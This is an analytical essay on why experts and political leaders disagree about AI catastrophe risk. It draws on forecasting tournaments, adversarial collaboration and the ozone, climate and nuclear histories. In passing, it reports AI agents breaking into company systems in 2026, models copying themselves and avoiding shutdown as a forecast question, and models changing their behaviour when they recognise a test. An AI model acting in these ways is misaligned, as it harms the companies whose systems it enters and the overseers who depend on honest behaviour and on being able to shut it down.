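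Yet both analysts give a model a 60% chance of failing the next test. They disagree only about what the failures mean. In this simple case, they would have thought such a stalemate unlikely in advance, but the general result is stronger. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that, roughly speaking, a small doubt about how to read the evidence can prevent agreement unless people think a large misreading is far less likely than a small one.

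### One incident, two readings

Disagreement over how to read evidence can have a large effect after a single incident. Suppose a worried observer gives catastrophe a 20% chance, a sceptic gives it 1%, and then an AI agent breaks into a company's computer systems. The worried observer thinks this is three times as likely if AI is heading for catastrophe as if it is not. The sceptic thinks it is only 1.2 times as likely, because careless companies would have such accidents in either case. The worried observer's estimate should then rise to about 43%, and the sceptic's to about 1.2%.

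The worried observer's odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, or from a probability of 20% to about 43%. The sceptic's rise from 1:99 to 1.2:99, or from 1% to about 1.2%. Both did the arithmetic correctly, and the same incident made both more worried, but the gap between them widened from 19 percentage points to almost 42.

| Independent incidents | Worried observer, ratio 3 | Sceptic who accepts a ratio of 3 | Sceptic who uses 1.2 |
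|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 1% |
| 1 | 43% | 2.9% | 1.2% |
| 3 | 87% | 21% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 98% | 71% | 2.5% |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 99.8% | 5.9% |

If the sceptic accepts the ratio of 3, ten incidents take both observers above 99%, but the gap between them first grows, reaching about 66 points after three incidents, before it shrinks. A widening gap may therefore be an early stage of agreement or a sign that someone is ignoring the evidence, and the gap alone isn't enough to tell which.

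The ten incidents also have to be independent. Several of the 2026 breaches happened during companies' own tests, so someone who blames careless testing can count them as a single piece of evidence.

### The persuasion tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people. Some were specialists in threats such as AI, nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, and others were superforecasters. They first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with people from their own group, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could earn bonuses for persuasive explanations and for predicting what other participants would say.

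The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. AI specialists and superforecasters disagreed more about AI than about any other threat. The median AI specialist gave a 12% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe by 2100, meaning the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and a 3% chance that it would cause extinction. The median superforecaster gave 2.13% and 0.38%.

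The two groups often agreed about AI in the near future, as the two analysts did about the next test, but the groups disagreed about AI's long-term effects.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that the participants' continued disagreement would be puzzling if they had weighed the evidence as Bayesians should. They find it less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views, especially on questions that won't be settled soon enough to prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Even after four months of discussion, they also overestimated how worried the others were.

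The format may partly explain why participants didn't converge. Some who commented on the announcement recalled waiting more than a week for replies, struggling with hastily written notes, and knowing their teammates mostly as anonymous usernames. One suspected that strong team identities had made both sides stubborn. Another reader pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The tournament was therefore a fair test of written argument between busy strangers, but it didn't show whether people would converge if they talked properly.

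### Eight weeks of argument

The institute designed its next experiment to answer that objection. In April and May 2023 it ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents try to describe each other's views fairly and agree on what evidence would change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues described it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024) and in a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

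Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, took part in the project with 11 people concerned about AI, most of them safety researchers or generalists who knew the field. The sceptics read the main arguments for AI risk and could question experts from Google DeepMind, a British research agency and Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, and had to summarise that person's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

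The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Median answers | Sceptics | Concerned group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
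| AI outperforms people in nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The discussions explain less of the small convergence than they seem to. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, three of them because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. One halved an estimate of 60%, partly because leading figures had just signed a public statement. This is a small example of Sundar Pichai's argument, since news that others were alarmed made these forecasters less alarmed. But they were counting on a political response, and the American part of it lasted less than two years.

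The disagreement probably didn't come mainly from misunderstanding, because at the end both groups could list the other side's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. The sceptics thought extinction would require many unlikely steps in a short time, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theory should count for little without real examples. The concerned group thought that AI systems with almost any goal would benefit from gaining power and resources, and that nobody knew how to give them safe goals.

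The two groups also had different views of how the world works. The sceptics assumed that it usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived.

The table suggests that they disagree more about timing than about the danger itself. They nearly agree that severe harm is quite likely within a thousand years, although that question also covered outcomes much milder than extinction. But a government would need entirely different policies for a danger that mostly falls before 2100 than for one spread over the next millennium.

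The experiment had only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so it can't show how people with moderate views would behave. But its results are not unusual for the method. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that, among scholars asked about adversarial collaborations in general, about 34% said someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% said there was no shift and 41% said it was complicated. Those scholars could usually run an experiment together, which isn't possible for human extinction.

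### What would change their minds?

The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible cruxes, meaning questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates for 2100. They forecast the answers to the most promising ones and said how each answer would affect their view of the risk.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude by the end of 2030 that the leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down on the open internet. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. If an evaluator did conclude this, the median sceptic's estimate of existential catastrophe would rise tenfold, but only to 1%. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned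 participant.

That average hides cases where evidence would widen the gap. One typical pair, whom the researchers call Blake and Yael, began at 0.2% and 22.9%. If an evaluator did find these abilities, Blake would move to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so the gap would grow from about 23 points to 30. Their answers imply likelihood ratios of about 1.1 and 1.5, a milder version of the invented observers' disagreement. If no evaluator found the abilities, Yael would drop to 19.4% and the gap would shrink to 19 points. People who hope that mounting danger will unite decision-makers need bad news to narrow the gap, but for this pair only good news would.

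The participants sometimes disagreed about whether a piece of evidence should raise or lower their estimate of the risk. Ten of them said existential catastrophe would be more likely if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a year before 2070, eight said it would be less likely, and four said it would make no difference. Both groups of participants were divided on this question. Some saw such growth as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, while others thought it would show that people could control powerful AI well enough to make money from it.

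For each group, the most informative crux before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median concerned participant would lower their estimate to 6% if at least three of five named safety researchers said they had halved their own. That news wouldn't change the median sceptic's estimate, but it would rise to 1% if superforecasters as a group became much more worried.

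It can be sensible to change your mind when people whose judgement you trust change theirs, because they have probably learned something. The researchers think people are more likely to follow others for this reason than from a wish to fit in. But if each group follows the people it trusts, the same announcement can persuade one group and not the other.

The most extreme sceptic began at 0.0000001%, or one in a billion. Because that is not zero, Blackwell and Dubins's result still allows for convergence. But even if this person accepted a likelihood ratio of 3 for every incident, it would take 19 independent incidents to bring the estimate above 50%.

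### Which side forecast AI progress better?

When people disagree about a distant event, an obvious way to decide whom to trust is to check their forecasts of nearer ones. By September 2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both the specialists and the superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. On four measures of that progress, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the specialists. An AI system reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and the specialists 8.6%.

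On each of the four measures, the specialists had given the actual outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters had. If the four outcomes were independent, the evidence would favour the specialists' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But they are closely related, because most or all of them can be explained by language models improving faster than expected. The true ratio is probably much closer to the ratio for a single question.

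The specialists had no such advantage on other subjects. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 per kilogram by 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Perhaps the specialists expected all technology to advance quickly, which was right for AI but not for hydrogen. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and a typical member of either group did no better than a forecast of no change.

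Checking people's short-run forecasts did little to settle the argument about catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between how accurate those forecasts had been and how likely people thought disaster was by 2100. The adversarial collaboration helps to explain why. Its sceptics already expected very capable AI this century, and most advances in AI capabilities hardly changed their estimates of existential catastrophe. A superforecaster could therefore be surprised by an AI winning an Olympiad gold medal and still not think catastrophe much more likely.

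The later check still favours the worried side on timing. Anyone who expected that medal in 2035, as the median superforecaster did, should now expect other milestones earlier too. In the institute's newer panel, superforecasters' view of AI's likely effects on society has moved closer to that of the experts, which suggests that they have begun to make this adjustment.

### A different model of the world

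Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to become about as important as electricity or the internet, but over decades. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat inventing AI methods, building useful products and adopting those products as separate steps. Laboratories can invent methods quickly, but hospitals and banks have to reorganise their work around a new tool, and in dangerous settings they also need proof that it is safe. Factories took about 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and production lines.

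Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to loss of control. They argue that a system is dangerous because of its power rather than its intelligence, and that people can decide how much power to give it. Companies can restrict what an AI system may access, monitor it and install automatic cut-offs, as they do with other risky machinery. They also think nobody can estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on it. They want governments to favour measures that would help regardless of who is right about the risk, and they warn that restricting AI to a few companies to prevent one kind of disaster could make society more vulnerable to others.

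Someone with this model can accept every report of AI progress without becoming much more afraid. They think the limits on AI's effects lie mostly in adoption, and a record test score is evidence about invention, so they consider the score about equally likely whether or not a catastrophe is coming. Someone who expects AI to improve itself rapidly takes the same score as evidence that the danger is nearer, so sending both of them more test results will not resolve their disagreement.

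In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Scott Alexander and the AI Futures Project replied that people had taken up chatbots much faster than earlier technologies, often without waiting for their employers. Their more serious objection is that the most dangerous stage may not require adoption at all, because a company could use AI to do AI research inside its own data centres, where no hospital or regulator would slow it down. In September 2026 Dario Amodei said that AI had begun to help build its successors, which strengthens this objection. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that research has its own bottlenecks, such as the time and scarce computing power that experiments require.

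The breaches of 2026 gave a little support to both sides. The agents got access that nobody meant to give them, so people may have less control over an AI system's power than Narayanan and Kapoor assume. But some of the remedies, such as properly isolated networks, are the ordinary safeguards they recommend.

The two camps found some agreement in November 2025, when Narayanan, Kapoor and several people who wrote *AI 2027* published a list of shared views in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that aligning it was an unsolved problem, and that AI able to do everything people can would not be a normal technology if it arrived soon. They also agreed that governments should watch for companies secretly using AI to make explosive progress. They did not agree on how likely or how near any of this was. The *Asterisk* group still found more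 common ground than the forecasters did in eight weeks, and found it by asking what each side would accept instead of trying to change each other's estimates.

### Interest and loyalty

The examples so far assume that everyone wants to know the truth. The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people who want to reach a conclusion can do so only if they find reasons that seem respectable. They search their memories and the evidence for such reasons, usually without noticing. An executive who stands to lose billions in a slowdown can accept that an AI agent broke into a company, yet settle on a likelihood ratio of 1.2, which barely changes their estimate of the risk. There are always decent arguments for a ratio that low. A safety researcher whose career depends on AI being dangerous may settle on 3 just as sincerely.

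In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 48 students two invented studies of the death penalty, one suggesting that it deterred murder and one suggesting that it did not. Both supporters and opponents of the death penalty thought the study that matched their view was better, and said afterwards that they held that view more strongly.

Judging a surprising study harshly can be reasonable, because a study that contradicts a well-grounded belief is more likely to be flawed. Later work also suggests that people are less stubborn than they had seemed. In three large experiments, Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock gave Americans evidence about gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. People on both sides generally shifted their views in the direction of the evidence, and the researchers found little sign that anyone shifted against it. But when both sides shift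 in the same direction by similar amounts, they still disagree about as much as before.

*Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier work in which a chatbot answered each person's own reasons with relevant facts and produced a substantial, lasting drop in conspiracy belief. According to the paper's full title, dialogues with AI also worked when people thought they were talking to a human. These results suggest that argument can change the minds of people who are motivated to hold a belief. However, the chatbot could offer well-established facts, and both sides already accept the best facts about AI catastrophe.

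In a survey of 1,540 Americans published in 2012, Dan Kahan and colleagues found that the people who were best at science and arithmetic were the most divided along cultural lines about the risks of climate change. If people disagreed because they knew too little science, this group should have agreed most. Kahan argues that one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but a large effect on that person's standing among friends, and that people who reason well are better at defending the opinion their friends expect.

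Opinions about AI risk are not yet that tribal. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups gave only a 20% chance that by 2030 one American party's voters would be at least twice as likely as the other's to call AI a top priority. The median participants said such a split would not change their estimates of the risk. That is reasonable, since voters' loyalties don't affect how an AI system behaves. But if Kahan is right, those loyalties would affect whether further evidence brought people together, and more expert briefings could then push them further apart.

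### From forecasters to ministers

The forecasters had advantages that ministers and chief executives lack. Rosenberg and colleagues paid them for their time, gave them moderators, and withheld their names from the published report, so they could change their minds without losing an election or hurting a company's share price. If people in those conditions barely changed their views, leaders who have taken a public position will probably find it harder to change theirs.

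Leaders also rarely meet Aumann's conditions. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, the tournament's lead author, observes that people at congressional hearings and policy workshops assume the risks are big enough to matter, but that hardly any of them say what belief they are starting from. Without that information, they can't correct for each other's priors.

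In other ways, the experiments may make convergence look harder than it is. The institute chose its sceptics and concerned participants because they already had firm, opposing views. Many ministers have no firm views, and newcomers are easier to persuade. In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about the case against building superintelligence, then answered questions and counterarguments. Surveys were completed before and after the talk by 89 people. Beforehand, those who knew the subject well and those who did not gave similar estimates of the risk. Afterwards, nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

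*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* is modest evidence, because the audience chose to attend, most of them were already worried, and Soares co-wrote the study. But hearing the same arguments for an hour seems to have created a gap between the views of newcomers and experts. A minister may react as the newcomers did, and would perhaps have moved the other way after an hour with Narayanan. Leaders of different countries could easily reach different conclusions because different people briefed them first.

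Ministers have trusted advisers, just as the forecasters had trusted peers. Norway's prime minister, for example, acted on company leaders' warnings. If advisers in several capitals changed their minds together, their governments might quickly follow, even after years of failing to persuade each other. But American and Chinese presidents have almost no advisers in common.

Kahan's explanation also applies less well to people in power. An ordinary voter loses very little by being wrong about AI, because one voter's opinion has almost no effect on what happens. A president's opinion can change what companies build, so a president has a much stronger reason to get it right. But a president also depends more than a voter does on the approval of their own side.

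Leaders may not have to agree on the probability of catastrophe. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought the policy response to a 1% chance of losing most of humanity should be the same as to a 25% chance. Two governments with those estimates could both find the danger intolerable. But the median sceptic's final estimate of existential catastrophe was only 0.12%, and a finance minister who accepted that figure might reasonably give priority to other spending.

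## Have leaders come to share a view of earlier global dangers?

The forecasting experiments involved small groups of people who had little to lose by changing their minds. Presidents and company heads have faced the same kind of argument with far more at stake, when scientists or advisers warned them about the ozone layer, the climate and nuclear war. They came to share a view on ozone in about 14 years. They are still divided over climate change more than 35 years after the first UN assessment. American and Soviet leaders came to agree that nobody could win a nuclear war, but kept thousands of weapons ready for one.

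### Ozone, and what moved DuPont

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed in *Nature* that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen without being used up, so one chlorine atom can destroy many ozone molecules. With less ozone, more ultraviolet light reaches the ground and causes more skin cancer.

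Nobody had yet observed any such loss. DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs, promised to stop making them if credible research showed a significant threat, and helped pay for the research. The company also warned of the cost to industries employing more than 200,000 Americans (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). Consumers acted before the research was finished. Johnson Wax dropped CFCs from its spray cans in 1975, other companies followed, and American regulators then banned CFCs in most spray cans.

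Forecasts of ozone loss became less alarming for a while. The US National Academy of Sciences had predicted an eventual loss of 16%, but in 1982 and 1983 it lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%. DuPont had already identified several substitutes for CFCs, but they cost more, so customers had no reason to switch, and the company stopped funding work on them.

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring, which no model had predicted. Researchers disagreed about the cause, but the picture of a hole in the sky alarmed the public in a way that a declining trend had not. In September 1986 DuPont endorsed a worldwide limit on CFC emissions. It still denied any immediate danger and pointed out that measurements showed no persistent change in global ozone over 20 years. It justified the limit by arguing that CFC production was growing again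 and nobody could specify a safe rate of growth. The company had changed its policy without much changing its reading of the evidence. A year later, governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production by 2000.

DuPont changed its position again in March 1988, much faster than before. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, told US senators in a letter that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions" (quoted in the campaign pamphlet *Du Pont*). On 15 March an international panel reported that ozone had already fallen by 1.7% to 3% over the northern hemisphere, and by up to 6% in winter. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs altogether.

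The new measurements, rather than the substitutes, are the obvious explanation for the timing. DuPont knew of substitutes by 1980 and did nothing with them for six years, so their existence alone did not make it act. The substitutes also did not improve during those three weeks in 1988. The Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* reported that month that the most promising one still needed at least five years of safety tests.

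Maxwell and Briscoe think DuPont's key decision was the one it made in 1986, and that profit explains much of it. CFCs had become a barely profitable commodity. The substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and few rivals could make them, but they had no market until governments restricted CFCs. A DuPont manager later told Congress that nobody had discussed money in the week of the 1988 decision, which may well be true, since the company had already considered the money in 1986.

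Most buyers could easily afford the change. If a $600 refrigerator contains $2 worth of coolant and the coolant becomes ten times as expensive, the refrigerator costs $618, or 3% more. Because substitutes were available, accepting the danger would cost little, but the ozone hole and the threat of strict American laws determined when DuPont accepted it. Without the hole, the substitutes would probably have remained unused.

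Sceptical governments changed position for similarly mixed reasons. Britain and France had rejected the American ban on spray cans, and their producers, ICI and Atochem, had gained market share as a result. When DuPont called for a global limit, European producers suspected that it had secretly perfected a substitute. Margaret Thatcher's government changed position only after the Protocol. It hosted a conference on saving the ozone layer in March 1989, by which time ICI was developing its own substitutes.

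### Experts with a shared view

Peter Haas's *Introduction* (1992), which opens a journal issue on the subject, offers a theory of how scientists' opinions reach governments. Haas calls a network of recognised experts an epistemic community if its members share values, beliefs about what causes a problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical aim. Leaders who face a technical problem often don't know what is in their country's interest, so they ask such experts. Some of the experts then take posts in ministries and international bodies, where their view becomes routine. If members of one community advise several governments, those governments may reach the same view without persuading each other.

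Ozone depletion is a good example. Haas's *Banning chlorofluorocarbons* (1992) describes a community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers who took the findings to both governments and manufacturers. The community extended into DuPont, where Mac McFarland, a company scientist, sat on the panel that reported in March 1988. He and a colleague advised their managers to phase out CFCs, so the managers could rely on their own scientists rather than an environmental group.

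Haas admits that power limits what experts can do. John Ikenberry, a contributor to the journal issue, studied the economists who planned the post-war economic order and found that their shared views prevailed only in areas away from "the political whirl". Refrigerator gases were such an area for most politicians, but energy has never been one.

### Climate: more evidence, more division

In 1990 the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, was certain that human emissions would strengthen the natural greenhouse effect, but it expected that scientists would need at least another decade to detect the change unequivocally. By 2007 it considered it more than 90% likely that human activity had caused most of the recent warming, and in 2021 it said that humans had unequivocally warmed the climate. When John Cook and colleagues reviewed nearly 12,000 research abstracts in 2013, 97% of those that took a position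 attributed the warming to humans. Climate science therefore has an epistemic community at least as united as the one for ozone, and governments approve the panel's summaries.

Political leaders were less divided over climate change at the start than they are now. Thatcher warned the UN about it in 1989, and George H. W. Bush promised during his 1988 campaign to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In Gallup polls of the late 1990s, just under half of Democrats and a similar share of Republicans said that global warming had already begun. By 2008, about three quarters of Democrats said so, but only about two fifths of Republicans did. Thatcher mocked climate alarm in a 2002 book. Donald Trump, who has compared warnings about AI to those about the climate, ordered the United States out of the IPCC and the 1992 climate convention in January 2026.

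Companies paid for some of this division. The Global Climate Coalition, which represented oil, coal and car companies, publicly questioned the science in the 1990s. Its own technical advisers had written in a 1995 draft that the basic science of the greenhouse effect could not be denied. A 1998 plan drawn up at the American Petroleum Institute defined victory partly as average citizens recognising "uncertainties" in climate science. The campaigners could discourage action without winning the scientific argument, because people who think experts are still arguing see little reason to act. A television debate with one scientist from each side makes scientists look evenly split, even if 97% of them are on one side.

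In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway connect this campaign to earlier ones over tobacco and nuclear weapons. According to Knoblauch's (2014) summary of the book, hardline anticommunists founded the George C. Marshall Institute to oppose scientists who favoured arms control. So some of the doubters were probably motivated more by hostility to regulation and the left than by oil money, and better evidence about the climate would not have removed that motive.

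Organised doubt probably prolonged the division more than it created it. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. Many of those senators accepted the science but worried about the cost. The CFC industry had also organised a lobby, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, but it dropped its opposition in 1986, when its members saw a way to prosper without CFCs. Oil companies had no similar way to prosper without oil. Maxwell and Briscoe predicted in 1997 that climate policy would be harder because its costs would fall heavily on a few industries while its benefits were spread thinly.

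Solar and wind power have since become cheap, yet American voters remain divided over climate change. Once people's views of a danger become a mark of political loyalty, removing the original economic reason for denying it doesn't quickly end the division.

### Nuclear war: Cuba, winter and a war scare

Leaders knew what a nuclear bomb does to a city without having to model it. But they could still doubt that a war might start by accident, or that the other side feared war as much as they did.

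During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, many officials lost the first of these doubts. Fyodor Burlatsky, who worked for the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee and knew Nikita Khrushchev, recalled in WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that on the worst day of the crisis a colleague asked whether he had sent his family to the country in case of an American attack. He said Khrushchev had seen nuclear weapons as a way to draw level with the United States, but felt after the crisis that nobody could use them. Khrushchev's letter to John F. Kennedy of 28 October, quoted in Unredacted's *Document Friday* (2010), supports this account. In it, he complained that his forces could easily have mistaken a stray American plane for a nuclear attack. Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even, according to his aide Theodore Sorensen. The next year, the two leaders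 agreed to ban most nuclear tests.

Such recollections need checking. Burlatsky also said that Soviet and American participants had all concluded there were no nuclear warheads in Cuba, but there were. Sorensen later admitted that he had edited Robert Kennedy's memoir to conceal the explicit deal to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. The change of view was also fragile. Within two years President Kennedy was dead and Khrushchev had lost power, and Burlatsky says that Leonid Brezhnev continued the build-up, perhaps without giving the future much thought.

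In October 1983 the astronomer Carl Sagan publicised the theory of nuclear winter, which held that smoke from burning cities might block enough sunlight to cool much of the Earth for months. If so, a country could ruin itself by attacking, even if nobody fired back. Mikhail Gorbachev told Salon that this research had been "a great stimulus to us" to act (*Mikhail Gorbachev explains what's rotten in Russia*, 2000). Scientists close to him could explain it. In *Citizen Scientist* (Von Hippel and Kurokawa, 2021), the American physicist Frank von Hippel describes working with Gorbachev's advisers on ways to end the arms race. Their collaboration is close to Haas's idea of a community that crosses borders.

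Historians disagree about how much the theory of nuclear winter mattered. Lawrence Badash concluded that it did little to shape policy. Rubinson (2014) argues in *The Global Effects of Nuclear Winter* that it influenced debate in both countries. Knoblauch, reviewing Rubinson's article, accepts that Gorbachev listened but notes that he also had a failing economy to rescue. Retired leaders may overstate the role of science in their decisions and understate that of money. The Soviet state also did not want its own people to hear much about the danger. It tried the activist Vladimir Brodsky for "aggravated hooliganism" after he publicised it, and he was still in prison in late 1985, months after Gorbachev came to power. Badash found that the Reagan administration treated nuclear winter as an argument for deterrence and missile defence. Leaders could therefore accept the theory and still draw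 opposite conclusions from it.

In November 1983, a few weeks after Sagan's announcement, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who was spying for Britain, reported that Moscow feared the exercise was cover for a real attack. Ronald Reagan wrote in his diary on 18 November that the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that somebody should reassure them. In June 1984, he wrote that "maybe they are scared of us" and that he wanted to discuss it face to face.

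Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, reproduces these entries along with documents that show a dispute inside the CIA. In May 1984, CIA analysts concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of imminent war. A month later the agency's director, William Casey, told Reagan that the expense of Soviet military measures suggested the fear was real.

The analysts may have been right. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't*, searched the archives of former Soviet allies and found no sign that Soviet leaders expected an attack. At its first meeting after the exercise, the Politburo discussed only domestic matters. The Soviet alliance had also ended its alert on 9 November, the day the exercise moved on to nuclear weapons. Miles traces most of the evidence for a near-disaster to Gordievsky alone. The CIA's *The 1983 War Scare* takes Soviet fear more seriously, because the Soviet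 leader Yuri Andropov had publicly accused Reagan of planning a nuclear war. Much of the KGB's archive remains closed, but Miles has the better evidence about the exercise itself. He does not deny that Soviet leaders feared a war. In June 1983, Andropov had told an American visitor that war could start through miscalculation.

If Miles is right, Reagan came closer to understanding Soviet fears partly because of a crisis that hardly happened. He was also ready to be persuaded. According to the Heritage Foundation's review of *1983* and *The Brink*, he had talked about abolishing nuclear weapons since the 1960s. In 1983 he learned mostly about his opponents. Two years later in Geneva, he and Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", which turned their private beliefs into common knowledge. They still disagreed about missile defence, which Reagan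 saw as protection and Gorbachev as a threat.

### Which of these conditions does AI meet?

The three histories suggest five conditions that help leaders come to share a view of a danger. Three cases are too few to show how much each condition matters, especially since nearly all five were present together in the ozone case.

| | Ozone | Climate | Nuclear war | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | A hole that returned every spring | Slow warming, hard to notice at first | Two destroyed cities | Break-ins with slight damage |
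| Measurable cause | Chlorine in the stratosphere | Carbon dioxide in the air | Obvious | Disputed |
| Few producers | Fewer than six major ones | Nearly everyone | Mainly two governments | A handful at the frontier |
| Cheap alternatives | For most uses | Only recently | None that both sides trusted | Only for some uses |
| Trusted experts | One community, heard even in industry | One community, distrusted by many on the right | Advisers close to some leaders | Rival camps |

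The ozone hole had hurt very few people when scientists found it, so a warning doesn't need casualties to be persuasive. The break-ins of 2026 also hurt very few people. But the hole came back each year, and any country with the right instruments could measure it, whereas AI incidents are separate events and outsiders depend on the companies for most of the details. Some AI models can also recognise a test and may change their behaviour, a problem scientists didn't have with chlorine.

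Research flights in 1987 settled most of the argument about what caused the ozone hole by detecting chlorine monoxide, a product of the reaction that destroys ozone. Researchers have no comparable measurement of how close an AI system is to escaping control. Governments can count chips and estimate the computing power used to train a model, but this is a poor substitute because two models trained with equal computing power may behave very differently, whereas a tonne of a given CFC does the same damage whoever makes it.

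AI's most favorable feature in this comparison is its small number of producers, since a few executives and two governments could change most of what happens at the frontier. But anyone can copy a model once its developer has published the weights, which isn't true of a chemical plant. No government believed that leading the world in refrigerants would make it the dominant military power, so in that respect AI is closer to nuclear weapons. A nuclear rival's missiles were plainly dangerous, however, whereas a government that fears losing control of AI must also fear its own country's systems.

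The lack of an alternative may be the biggest obstacle. Refrigerator buyers didn't care which gas kept their food cold, but buyers of AI agents want systems that can do difficult work unsupervised, and that same ability makes the systems dangerous. Narrow tools could replace agents for some jobs. The nearest equivalent to DuPont's new coolants would be a cheap way to make powerful AI reliably safe. A developer that had one would gain from rules requiring it, and its rivals would accuse it of seeking those rules for profit, as critics already accuse Anthropic. A profit motive wouldn't show that the danger was false, since DuPont expected to profit from regulation and CFCs were in fact destroying the ozone layer.

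AI researchers as a whole also fail Haas's test for an epistemic community. They disagree about what would cause a catastrophe and whether theoretical arguments count as evidence without real examples. Those who fear loss of control and those who expect AI to be a normal technology may each form a community of their own, so a minister can choose advisers from either. The new UN scientific panel might eventually give governments a common source of advice, but the IPCC has done that for decades without ending the political division over climate.

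Leaders also had time to be wrong about ozone, because the damage built up slowly enough that the ozone layer can still recover. DuPont took 14 years to go from disputing Molina and Rowland's theory to abandoning its product. If leaders change their minds about AI at the same pace, they will do so in about 2040, more than a decade after the date by which Dario Amodei fears serious danger.
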